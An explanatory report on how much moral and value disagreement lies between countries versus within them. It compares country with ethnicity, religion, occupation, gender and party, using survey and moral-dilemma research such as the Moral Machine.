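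The 17% share for corruption in the World Values Survey is not evidence against a low share for dishonesty, because the corruption questions are largely about how corrupt people believe their country to be. Someone who thinks local officials constantly take bribes may strongly condemn bribery. Countries differ in how much corruption they have, so people's descriptions of it should differ by country even if everyone has the same moral view.

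The between-country share of variation is larger for sexual questions than for dishonesty partly because most people in most countries condemn bribery, which leaves little room for national averages to differ. Suppose that 2% of people in one country and 6% in another think a bribe can be justified. If the countries count equally, the between-country share is 1%. If 20% in the first country and 60% in the second think homosexuality can be justified, acceptance is again three times as high in the second country, but the share is 17%.

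One plausible reason people agree about bribery is that bribery and tax cheating have victims in any society that depends on shared rules, so religious and secular moral codes both condemn them. People disagree about whether sex between consenting adults harms anyone, and many religions have strict rules about it. Countries differ greatly in how religious they are, which can lead them to disagree about homosexuality or divorce but not about bribery.

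Palikot and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the differences between domains. They proposed all three after seeing the results, and they don't favor any one of them.

- **Chronology:** older areas of life, such as religion, have had more time to diverge than recent ones, such as science. This fits religion and science but, by their own account, fails to explain the large differences over sexuality and corruption.
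- **Complexity:** views that depend on many factors vary more. Religion has many causes, including geography and population density, and it influences sexual attitudes in turn. This explanation works for religion and sexuality but not for corruption.
- **Evolutionary flexibility:** children can't survive without care, so societies have little freedom in whether to value family. Evolution doesn't impose a particular ideal of sexual conduct, so norms can differ.

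The third explanation would also fit agreement about dishonesty if groups need a minimum of trust to function. But evolutionary reasons are easy to find for any pattern, and none of these surveys tests one.

*What Kinds of Value Motives* describes earlier research in which the average importance of broad values in a country predicted the moral attitudes of individuals there. Modest differences in national values can therefore accompany large differences in moral judgements. The paper treats the question of which values are responsible as open.

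The country share for such questions can change over time. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared answers to 40 World Values Survey questions across 76 countries that had taken part more than once. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the country averages at each point in time. Values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression have diverged, particularly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. They include among these values views on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience.

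When countries' average answers move further apart, the share of variation that lies between countries rises, unless disagreement within countries grows as well. If the share is 20% and the standard deviation of the country averages rises by a fifth, the variance between countries rises by 44%. The share then becomes about 26% if the variance within countries stays the same. The share for a given moral question can therefore change from one survey wave to the next.

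### How values compare with personality

Personality is a useful comparison for judging whether a country share of 8% or 15% is large, because few people believe that countries determine whether their residents are sociable or anxious. *The economics of global personality diversity* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 760,242 people in 135 countries who had taken a 300-question test measuring 30 facets of personality. Country accounted for 3.3% of the variance in the median facet. The share ranged from about 1% for gregariousness to about 18% for cheerfulness, and was roughly 10% or more for only four facets. The sample is very uneven, since about three fifths of participants were American.

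The between-country shares for sexuality and religion are eight or nine times the typical 3.3% for personality. The 8% for Schwartz's values is also higher, but the values and personality figures come from different samples. When Saucier and colleagues asked the same students both sets of questions, the averages were almost the same, at 8% for values and 7% for personality.

*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* makes the same comparison among 144,857 workers, divided into 31 language groups instead of countries. Language explained between 7% and 17% of the variance in the value dimensions and between 3% and 12% in the personality dimensions, but the shares for values were not significantly larger. The paper concludes that language groups do not strongly determine personal values when personality is the standard of comparison.

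This comparison is less precise than the number of workers suggests. The uncertainty in an ICC depends largely on the number of groups when each group is large. If the groups are a random sample and their averages follow a normal distribution, the standard error is approximately

**share × (1 − share) × √(2 / (number of groups − 1))**

This is about 2.7 percentage points for a share of 12% and 31 groups, however many workers take part, so a true difference of a few points between values and personality could easily go undetected. The range for values is higher at both ends, so values may well depend somewhat more on language group than personality does. Language groups also combine countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico, so differences between those countries count as variation within a group.

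### Why published figures run from 2% to almost 40%

The lowest well-known figures come from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist whose 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* compared countries on dimensions such as individualism. Hofstede reported that country had a highly significant effect on all eight questions he analysed, but with a sample as large as his, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Wright and Van de Voorde (2007), in *Multi-Level Issues in International HRM*, describe how Gerhart and Fang (2005) calculated the ICC from Hofstede's published statistics. Country explained between 1% and 12% of the variance in the eight questions, with a median of 2% and a mean of 4%. Gerhart and Fang obtained similarly low figures, from 1.5% to 4.4%, from three other studies of individualism or the meaning of work.

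Much of the gap between these figures and the highest ones comes from the subject of the questions. Hofstede asked people about their own work values and working conditions, while Saucier and colleagues' highest figures are for religious practice. Their study alone covers most of the published range, from an average of 7% for personality to 39% for prayer and attendance, even though the same students answered all the questions. A researcher can therefore get a high or low figure for the importance of country by choosing which subject to ask about.

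Questions about people's own views also tend to show a smaller share of variation between countries than questions about their society. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, explains that people who describe their country may report what is typical there, or even a stereotype, which makes their answers more alike than their own values. The questions about customs in Saucier and colleagues' survey, which had a share of 22%, all began with "In this society". But this wording doesn't guarantee a high share. Another 43 questions about social practices also asked respondents to describe their society, and their average share was only 12%. Six questions about how strictly a country enforces its norms averaged 7%.

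Averaging answers before the analysis can increase the share too, because it removes much of the variation between individuals. Gerhart gives an example from GLOBE, a study of 17,730 middle managers in 951 organisations and 62 countries. The researchers first averaged the managers' descriptions of practices in each organisation. Country then explained 23% of the variance in those averages, ranging from 9% to 39% across the nine dimensions. Because the averaging had already removed the differences between managers in the same organisation, these percentages measure how much organisations differ by country, not how much individual managers do.

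The same thing happens when researchers combine several questions into one scale. Suppose country accounts for 8% of the variance in each of ten questions, and 30% of the remaining variance reflects stable differences between people that affect all ten. If countries differ in the same way on every question, country accounts for 19% of the variance in the average of the ten. Some researchers prefer the higher figure. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues argue in *On "Nationology"* that averaging removes random noise and brings out a nation's central tendencies. Palikot and colleagues cite their work for the claim that culture can explain up to 36% of the variance in some aspects of life. But a scale doesn't always produce a high share. Each facet in McCarthy and colleagues' study combines about ten questions, and the median country share was only 3.3%.

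The effect of the sample is harder to predict. Hofstede surveyed employees of a single company, IBM, who may have resembled each other more across countries than the general population does. Students in different countries may have more in common with each other than with their compatriots, as Palikot and colleagues note. Both would lower the variance between countries. But students are close in age and education, so a student sample also lowers the variance within countries. The share of variance that lies between countries rises or falls depending on which variance falls by the larger proportion. For religion, that share was higher among Saucier and colleagues' students (34%) than in Palikot and colleagues' general population samples (26%), though the questions differed.

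The choice of countries can matter even more. If Iceland and Romania count equally, the figures for acceptance of homosexuality give a between-country share of 64%. For Romania and Russia, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. Real surveys include many more countries, so their results are less extreme. But a survey of 19 European countries and one of 62 countries around the world still measure different things, because differences between Europe and Africa can't contribute to the European result.

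The country share can overstate the effect of culture, because countries also differ in their laws, wealth and institutions, and each of these can influence people's answers. Gerhart treats the country share as an upper limit on the effect of national culture. In the GLOBE data, country explained 23% of the total variance in organisational practices. Measures of national culture accounted for about 27% of that share, or only about 6% of the total variance. Palikot and colleagues caution that their results don't show whether cultural norms cause the differences between countries.

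## Do ethnicity, religion, class or politics capture more than country does?

In surveys that cover many subjects, country accounts for more of the variation in people's values than ethnicity, gender, age or education does, and countries differ more from one another than religions do. Political party is the main exception. Democrats and Republicans differ about as much on abortion as Americans and Swedes do. Some estimates for occupation are very high, but they are based on the averages of whole samples and can't tell us much about individuals.

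### Occupation and social class

The strongest case against country as a label comes from research on work. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework, which has four values:

- power distance, the acceptance of unequal power
- individualism, a preference for acting as an individual over acting as a member of a group
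- masculinity, Hofstede's name for valuing competition and success above care and quality of life
- uncertainty avoidance, discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations

A study of work-related cultural values grouped its data by country, then by other characteristics, and each time calculated the share of variance that lay between groups (the intraclass correlation). Across 32 countries and regions, country's share ranged from 16.6% for individualism to 20.8% for power distance. For power distance, the share was 50.1% for occupation and 32.2% for socioeconomic status, according to North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Nationality Is Not a Good Indicator of Work-Related Cultural Values*. Occupation and socioeconomic status also accounted for more of the variance than country did on individualism, but for less on the other two values. On masculinity, for example, occupation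 accounted for 12.8% and country for 18.5%.

Taras and colleagues conclude that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions and social classes than about the cultures of countries. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

Their data can't show this for individual lawyers, because each data point is the average of a sample, such as students or managers. As in the GLOBE study, averaging removes most of the disagreement among people in the same sample. Suppose occupation accounts for 5% of the variance among individuals, other differences between samples account for another 5%, and the remaining 90% is among people in the same sample. In averages of 100 people, the 90 shrinks to 0.9, and occupation's share becomes 5 divided by 10.9, or 46%. Occupation could therefore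 explain 50% of the variance among averages but very little among individuals. The country figures have the same problem. In Hofstede's data on individuals, country explained only about 4% of the variance on average.

Averaging also hides some group differences more than others. Researchers often recruit people with one occupation, so sample averages still reflect differences between occupations. Samples usually include both men and women, so averaging largely removes the differences between them. Taras and colleagues had to classify samples by their percentage of men, and found almost no variation between the resulting groups. But the averages of a sample that is 70% male and one that is 30% male would differ by only 40% of the gap between men and women, so the study could easily have missed a real gender difference.

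Some of the best-performing labels in the study are themselves properties of countries. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment each accounted for nearly half of the variance in power distance, more than twice country's share. At any one time, grouping samples by national unemployment rate only merges countries, so it cannot explain more variance than grouping by country. These labels probably did better because they also reflect change over time. Taras and colleagues matched each sample to conditions in the period when its data were collected. Power distance has fallen steadily around the world, so grouping by economic conditions can pick up differences between decades that grouping by country misses.

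Taras and colleagues also argue that country had an unfair advantage, because it divided the data into 32 groups while most other labels divided it into only five to ten. They therefore compare F-statistics, which adjust for the number of groups. By that measure, occupation did better than country even on masculinity, at 18.3 against 6.2. The F-statistic is a reasonable guide for someone who wants a classification with few categories, but it doesn't show how well a label predicts an answer. That depends on the share of variation that lies between groups.

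Answering this question requires data on individuals. Such data exist for ethnicity, religion and several demographic labels, and the between-group shares of moral disagreement are much lower.

### Ethnic groups within a country

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, measured how much ethnic groups in the same country differ in their values. They used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in 76 countries, and kept every question about norms, values and attitudes asked in at least 50 countries. The surveys record both language and ethnic group, and they used whichever more closely matched standard lists of each country's ethnic groups, so they classified Zambians by language and Venezuelans by race.

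Their measure is the fixation index (FST), which here compares how often two people from the same country disagree with how often two people from the same ethnic group within it do. They calculated it for each question and averaged the results. In the average country, only 1.2% of the variation in answers was between ethnic groups. When the economists used the same method with countries as the groups, the share was 7.4%, about six times as high. India had the largest share between ethnic groups, and even that was below 7.4%.

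The two figures have different denominators, since the 1.2% is a share of the variation within a country. If ethnicity captures 1.2% of the 92.6% of the world's variation that lies within countries, it adds about 1.1 percentage points to what country captures. Country and ethnicity together would then account for about 8.5% of the world's variation.

The true ethnic share may be even lower, because the formula doesn't correct for small groups. The average question had 1,497 respondents per country, and if they were split into ten groups, chance alone would produce a share of about 0.6%.

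The share stayed between 1% and 1.7% across all subjects, though ethnic groups differed somewhat more on religion, morals and national identity than on other subjects.

Ethnic differences are small but common. The economists ran a separate regression for each question in each country, with age, sex, education and household income as controls. Ethnicity was a statistically significant predictor in 43% of these regressions, compared with the 5% that chance would produce. The figure was above 60% in South Asia, East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but 17% in Latin America. On average, the controls alone explained 2.7% of the variance in answers, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%.

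FST can understate the difference between groups whose members also disagree with each other. Desmet and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size and four possible answers, *a* to *d*. If 10% of one group choose *a* and 90% choose *b*, while the other group does the reverse, FST is 64%. If instead the first group splits evenly between *a* and *b*, and the second evenly between *c* and *d*, the groups have no answers in common, but FST falls to 33%. To check whether this flaw affected their results, Desmet and colleagues used a second index without it. That index ranked countries almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the low ethnic shares don't seem to result from the flaw.

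A country with many ethnic groups doesn't necessarily have more disagreement about values. Across the 76 countries, the correlation between ethnic diversity and diversity of values was −0.03. Pakistan and Egypt have many ethnic groups but relatively uniform values, while Germany and South Korea are ethnically fairly homogeneous but have diverse values.

### Small ethnic shares and civil conflict

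The small ethnic share may still matter politically. Desmet and colleagues tested whether a country's ethnic diversity, its diversity of values, and the overlap between ethnicity and values, as measured by FST or their second index, predict civil war. They controlled for income, geography, legal origins and earlier conflict. Civil war was more likely where ethnicity and values overlapped more. Ethnic diversity and diversity of values had only weak effects, and diversity of values, if anything, made conflict less likely.

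Desmet and Wacziarg write in ProMarket that countries with larger value differences between ethnic groups also provide fewer public goods and have lower incomes. They therefore warn against dismissing small divides.

One possible reason is that leaders can use even a modest difference between groups to mobilise people who already share an identity. When disagreement cuts across ethnic groups, each person has some allies in the other groups. But the evidence is a correlation across countries, so it can't establish that the overlap between ethnicity and values causes conflict. War might push the values of ethnic groups apart, and poorer countries tend to have both more overlap and more conflict. The economists controlled for income, but this can't remove every difference between rich and poor countries.

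### Religion across borders

Religion is a harder test of country's importance, because the largest religions have followers in dozens of countries and teach explicitly about right and wrong. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) compared religious groups using World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. The answers date from 2005 to 2019 (LSE, *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, 2021). The researchers used FST to measure the distance between pairs of groups, so they could compare followers of one religion in different countries with followers of different religions in the same country.

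People with the same religion and a similar level of commitment to it had more similar values, both within a country and across borders. The pattern held without the questions that were openly about religion. It also held after controlling for demographic characteristics, the geographic and linguistic distance between groups, and government restrictions on religion. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A*, White gives the example of Buddhists in Thailand, who to some degree share values with Buddhists in China.

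Norenzayan says in the same interview that living in different countries still went with "much larger cultural differences" than having different religions. Followers of different religions in one country will therefore tend to be more alike than followers of one religion in different countries. Pew's finding that Muslims in Indonesia and Israel differ widely over abortion is consistent with this.

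People's values also vary with how religious they are, whatever their religion. White and colleagues found that people with little religious commitment resembled each other and differed from the highly religious. Christians, Muslims, Buddhists, Jews and Hindus had fairly similar patterns of values, while followers of smaller folk traditions were more distinct. According to LSE, Christians, Jews and Buddhists were quite close to people without a religion, but Hindus, Druze and ancestor worshippers were far from them. Most Hindus live in India, so some of their distance from non-religious people may be a difference between countries.

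Country and religion are hard to separate because countries differ in their religious make-up. *Religion and global cultural diversity* found that the importance people give to religion varies between countries five to ten times more than the importance they give to family, politics or work effort. The paper attributes part of this variation to differences among religious groups. If researchers grouped people by religion first, they would therefore attribute to religion some of the variation that they otherwise attribute to country.

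### Age, gender and education

Common demographic labels capture very little of people's values in general. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), the same three economists who studied ethnicity, compared several ways of grouping people. They used about 200 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey in 81 countries and reduced each country's answers to two main dimensions. On average, gender accounted for 1.29% of the variation along these dimensions, and education, split at the median level, accounted for 2.96%. The table shows how the shares differed in two of the countries.

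| | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.24% | 2.96% |
| United States | 1.07% | 4.89% |
| Average of 81 countries | 1.29% | 2.96% |

South Korea had the highest gender share of all 81 countries. The best evidence on age comes from the earlier study of ethnicity, in which age, sex, education and income together explained only 2.7% of the variance in people's answers on average, so age alone can't have explained more than that.

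*A New Way to Look at the Data* similarly finds that countries are less alike than groups defined by gender, age, education, income or religious denomination. It also reports relatively low similarity between countries on personal moral issues.

In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg (2018) used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. The questions cover subjects such as sex before marriage and confidence in large corporations, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They divided respondents in 11 ways, including by age, race, family income, region, religion and party, and described the divides between groups as small overall. With data up to 2018, Desmet and Wacziarg (2021) found that divides by religion and political orientation had grown in recent decades.

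### Where party separates people more than nationality

The political divide can be large on a few moral questions, most clearly abortion, even when the average across all subjects is small. The table shows the between-group share for several pairs of groups, calculated from the Pew figures at the start of this report and treating the two groups in each pair as equal in size. The figures for party and gender come from a different Pew report than those for countries, so small differences between rows mean little.

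| Groups compared | Consider abortion morally wrong | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans and Turks | 47% and 51% | 0.2% |
| American men and women | 51% and 44% | 0.5% |
| Republicans and Democrats | 71% and 24% | 22% |
| Americans and Swedes | 47% and 5% | 23% |
| Americans and Indonesians | 47% and 93% | 25% |

Americans of different parties disagree about abortion far more than Americans and Turks do. They disagree almost as much as Americans and Indonesians, even though Indonesia had one of the highest rates of opposition to abortion in Pew's survey. Knowing an American's party would therefore help a great deal in guessing their view of abortion, while knowing their gender would hardly help.

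The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers a wider range of moral concerns, and *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites research on how liberals and conservatives differ in their concern for purity. Psychologists usually report such gaps in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size and equal spread, a gap of *d* within-group standard deviations gives the following share:

**between-group share = d² / (d² + 4)**

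If two groups of equal size differ by half a standard deviation, 6% of the variance lies between them, and a difference of a full standard deviation raises that to 20%. In Saucier and colleagues' student samples, country accounted for an average of 12% of the variance in answers to 22 questions about moral foundations. Liberals and conservatives would have to differ by about 0.74 standard deviations to match that. They could plausibly differ that much on purity or authority, where they are known to disagree, and less than that on harm, where most people agree.

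### Why the share for politics is not like the share for age

Unlike age, political orientation partly consists of moral views, so finding that politics accounts for a high share of moral disagreement is less informative than it seems. People often choose a party because of their views on abortion, and may leave it if those views change. When a survey asks people to place themselves between left and right, they probably think of their opinions on such issues before answering.

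Sorting can create a large party share even when no one's moral views change. Suppose two parties have 100 members each, and half the members of each think abortion is wrong, so the party share is zero. Then 20 opponents of abortion move from the first party to the second, and 20 people who accept abortion move the other way. The first party now has 30 opponents and the second has 70, which makes the party share 16%. Party now predicts people's views much better than gender or education does.

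In the extreme case, if a researcher grouped people by their answer to the abortion question itself, the between-group share for that question would be 100%, but the grouping would not explain why people disagree.

Religion partly shares this problem. Most people grow up in a religion, but some leave because they reject its moral teaching, and a person's level of religious commitment is itself close to an attitude. People also partly choose their occupation, and those who value competition may look for competitive jobs. The share for any of these labels is still useful for predicting answers, but comparing it with the share for age or ethnicity is weak evidence of which label does more to form people's values.

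### Groups formed from the answers themselves

*Endogenous Partitions* takes this kind of grouping to its logical end. Instead of starting with a label, Desmet and colleagues look for the groups that best divide people by their answers. They do this separately for each country:

1. They convert the answers to each question to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers along which people vary most. In the main version, each person has a position on the first two of these components.
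3. A computer divides people into two groups and moves individuals between them until everyone is closer to the average of their own group than to the average of the other group.
4. The computer repeats the process 1,000 times from different random starting points. The economists keep the division with the least variation inside the groups.

They call this reducing "antagonism", defined as the average squared difference between members of the same group. The proportional fall in antagonism is mathematically equal to the between-group share. Two groups formed in this way accounted for 41.51% of the variation on average, about 14 times the share for education and 32 times the share for gender. Three groups accounted for about 60%, and five for 76%.

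Groups fitted to maximize the between-group share have to do at least as well as familiar labels on the data used to form them. Men and women, or people with more and less education, are just two of the possible ways to divide a country into two groups, so neither can have a higher share than the best possible division. This would be true even if the answers were random numbers.

A high share can also arise in a country without two distinct camps. Suppose people's positions on a single dimension follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Splitting the population at the average gives a between-group share of 2/π, or 64%, even though the people on either side of the cut are nearly identical. When the economists used only the first component, the average share was only slightly higher, at 68.49%. With two components, a bell-shaped population would give about 42% if the first component accounted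 for two thirds of the variance. The 41.51% is therefore about what one might expect from a population with no separate groups.

The result also covers only part of what people disagree about, because the two components summarise the main patterns in about 200 questions and leave out much of the variation in individual answers. When the economists combined respondents from the United States, China and Zimbabwe in one test, the first component explained 13% of the variance in their answers. A division that captured 68% of that component would account for about 9% of the variation in all the answers, which is much closer to the share for country in surveys of general values.

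A fairer comparison would form the groups from answers to one set of questions and test how well they predict answers to another. Fitted groups would lose much of their advantage unless people who agree about religion also agree about immigration and taxes.

The groups show which disagreements go together. In most countries, the two groups differ more over religion, homosexuality and abortion than over the importance of family or whether success comes from hard work or luck. Americans divide mainly over religious and moral values, while Nigerians divide largely over confidence in government and other institutions. Familiar categories such as sex and religion match these divisions only loosely. Across the 81 countries, the proportion of men differed between the two groups by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the proportion of people without a religion by 20.7 points.

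In the United States, the two groups were 2.14 points apart on a ten-point left-right political scale. This was the largest difference in any of the 81 countries, where the average difference was 0.65. Party may therefore predict moral views much less well in most other countries than in the United States.

Grouping people by their answers alone, without using country labels, can also separate them by country. When the economists divided the combined American, Chinese and Zimbabwean data into three groups, 96.5% of the Chinese respondents fell into one group and 98.2% of the Zimbabweans into another. The third group contained 79.5% of the Americans, and most of the other Americans were grouped with the Zimbabweans. These three countries are very different, which made their people easier to separate than East and West Germans. In 1997, East Germans made up 65% of one group and 28% of the other.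 By 2018, the figures were 20% and 10%, which suggests that the old border had become a weaker guide to people's values.

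## What do moral dilemma studies show about groups and individuals?

People in different countries usually lean the same way in moral dilemmas, though more strongly in some countries than in others, and most of the disagreement is among people in the same country. The three main cross-national studies don't report how much of the disagreement is between countries, but rough estimates are below 10% for most of the choices they cover. That is closer to the between-country share for general values than to the share for views on sexuality.

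### The Moral Machine

On the Moral Machine website, visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course and kill one group of characters, or swerve and kill another. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six preferences, two dilemmas each: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The site also varies whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group will die if the car stays on course.

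The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. The probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older group. Since one group must die, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time. This preference was among the three strongest, along with those for sparing humans and sparing more lives. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%.

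Awad and colleagues then sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preference for people who crossed legally was about equally strong in all three clusters.

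Some of these differences correlate with differences in institutions. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and people in poorer countries with weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

The same website offered three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, at least 200 from each country. The table's last column gives the chance that two people from a country with average approval disagree.

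| Dilemma | What the man can do | Average approval | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the car to a side track, where it kills one person | 81% | 31% |
| Loop | Divert it to a track that leads back to the five, where one person's body stops it | 72% | 40% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge into its path | 51% | 50% |

Approval followed this order in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues attribute the pattern to basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. Countries can share this order even when people within them disagree about a given dilemma. In a country with average approval of the Footbridge sacrifice, two randomly chosen people disagree about it half the time, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

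Approval levels varied more, from low in China and Japan to high in the United States. These countries are extreme even within their own regions, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between East and West. Across countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied, which is a group-by-item interaction.

Approval of the sacrifice was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships. The proposed explanation is that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace. For Footbridge, approval and relational mobility correlated at 0.64 across 23 countries, so relational mobility accounts for about 41% of the variance between countries. If country accounts for 4% of the variance among individuals, relational mobility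 accounts for less than 2%.

### What makes people reject a sacrifice

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested two possible reasons why people reject sacrificing one person to save others. They asked 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate how acceptable the sacrifice was, from 1 to 9. In one version, a man named Joe pushes a workman off a footbridge with a pole. In another, he hits a switch that opens a trap door under the workman. The result is the same, but only the push requires personal force.

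Participants rated the push as less acceptable in all three clusters of countries, by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. But people who read the same version still disagreed a great deal. Within each cluster, personal force accounted for only 2% to 6% of the variance in ratings, as calculated with the formula for two groups of equal size.

Bago and colleagues also tested whether personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. They found strong evidence for this in Western countries and inconclusive evidence elsewhere. The samples from Eastern countries were too small to show whether people there reason differently. The researchers had planned for 1,800 people in each cluster, but after exclusions they had 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern one. They excluded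 81% of all participants from the main analysis, most often for already knowing dilemmas of this kind.

Researchers found no evidence that people in collectivist countries find sacrifice less acceptable. An individual trait was more informative, since people who see life as a competition rated sacrifice as more acceptable.

People may differ by group more in their reasons than in their choices. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), preferred actions split almost evenly overall, but the principles people favoured varied with their first language. Spanish speakers, for example, emphasised collective well-being, while Russian speakers leaned towards duty. The even split combines many dilemmas, so it doesn't show how often people disagreed about the same one.

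### Estimating the between-country share

If approval of an action averages 50% across countries, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance between countries is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The total variance for yes-or-no answers is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the between-country share is 0.01/0.25, or 4%.

The Moral Machine's country results allow a similar estimate. The table gives a range containing every country's result, based on plots in the supplement to the 2018 study, and the between-country share under two assumptions about how countries are distributed over that range. Each country counts equally.

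| Choice | Range of national percentages | Share if countries are evenly spread | Share if half are at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 67.5% to 82.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Young over old | 65% to 85% | 2% | 5% |
| Women over men | 45% to 70% | 2% | 6% |
| Humans over pets | 60% to 90% | 4% | 12% |

The last column is an upper limit that real countries are unlikely to approach. However, with about 26 million possible dilemmas, two visitors rarely judged the same one, so the total variation includes differences between dilemmas. Country would probably account for a somewhat larger share of the disagreement about identical dilemmas.

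Everyone in the trolley study judged the same three dilemmas, but the paper doesn't give the standard deviation of the national percentages. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the between-country share would be 4% for Footbridge, 5% for Loop and 6.5% for Switch. At 15 points, the shares would be 9%, 11% and 15%. Some of the spread is due to chance, because samples of 200 people would give a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for Footbridge even if all countries were identical.

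### Why maps look more divided

A map of national averages shows one number for each country, so it leaves out disagreement within countries. In the invented example with a share of 4%, approval could easily range from 30% in some countries to 70% in others, and these countries would have very different colours on a map. Yet two people from the same country would disagree 48% of the time on average, compared with 50% for two people from different countries.

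The choice of scale can exaggerate the contrast further. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains that the Moral Machine's public website scores countries from 0 for the one with the weakest preference to 1 for the one with the strongest. For sparing more lives, Japan scores 0.00, China 0.21 and the United States 0.68. In every country in the 2018 study, people spared the larger group at least two thirds of the time, so Japan's score does not mean indifference to the number of deaths. The distance from 0 to 1 represents no more than about 15 percentage points.

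The three clusters have a similar problem, because Awad and colleagues rescaled all nine preferences to have the same spread across countries before forming the clusters. Small national differences in the preference for staying on course therefore counted as much as large differences in the preference for sparing humans over pets.

### Age, gender, education, religion and politics

Demographic characteristics are also weak predictors of a person's verdicts. In the Moral Machine, 492,921 visitors answered an optional survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. When Awad and colleagues included all six characteristics in one analysis, every effect on the nine preferences was below 0.1. Gender and religiosity had the most notable effects. Men's inclination to spare female characters was 0.06 lower than women's, and their inclination to spare humans over pets was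 0.09 higher. An increase of one standard deviation in religiosity was also associated with a 0.09 greater inclination to spare humans.

If these effects are changes in probability, gender accounts for about 1% of the variation in choices between humans and pets, and religiosity for about 4%. Age, education, income and politics appear to matter less. The apparently small effect of politics contrasts with the large party divide over abortion, perhaps because parties don't campaign on these dilemmas.

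None of the six characteristics reversed a preference. Conservatives and progressives, for example, both favoured the young on average, and so did more and less religious people. But about a quarter of all choices between young and old spared the older group.

Studies of sacrificial dilemmas find some differences by gender and age. *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments* cites research in which men endorsed sacrifices more often than women, and older adults less often than younger ones. According to a review in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, children tend to accept sacrifices more than adults do, but findings for adolescents are mixed.

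Small differences between samples don't always replicate. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Russians endorsed sacrifice less than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons. Awad and colleagues note in the trolley study that a larger comparison of Russians and Americans did not reproduce this difference.

### Separating a group's average from the spread of its members

National percentages can't show whether people in a country have stable moral differences or just answer inconsistently. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, developed a way to separate the two. They estimate each Moral Machine visitor's moral weights, which are the values the person places on features such as being young, old or a doctor. Their model has three steps:

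1. For each outcome, add up the person's weights for the features of everyone who would survive. Subtract the total for staying on course from the total for swerving, and call the difference *U*.
2. Convert *U* into the chance that the person chooses to swerve, which is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)). The chance is 50% when *U* is 0 and 88% when *U* is 2.
3. Treat each person's weights as a random draw from a normal distribution that belongs to the person's group:

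**person's weights ~ Normal(group average, group covariance)**

The group average describes the typical member. The covariance includes each weight's variance, which measures how much members differ in the value they place on that feature. It also shows which weights vary together. For instance, people who value infants highly probably also value pregnant women highly.

Researchers could use this model with data from several countries to estimate what share of the variance in each weight lies between countries. Suppose the weight for youth averages 1.0 in one country and 1.4 in another of the same size, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The variance is 0.04 between the countries and 1 within them, so the between-country share is 3.8%. Kim and colleagues did not calculate such shares. They illustrated the model with 1,287 verdicts from 99 people from Denmark.

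They also tested its predictions on samples of up to 128 people, drawn from 10,000 visitors. The model learned from each person's first eight verdicts and predicted the other five. It did better than both a model that gave everyone the same weights and one that estimated each person's weights without using the group, so information about the individual and about the group both improved the predictions.

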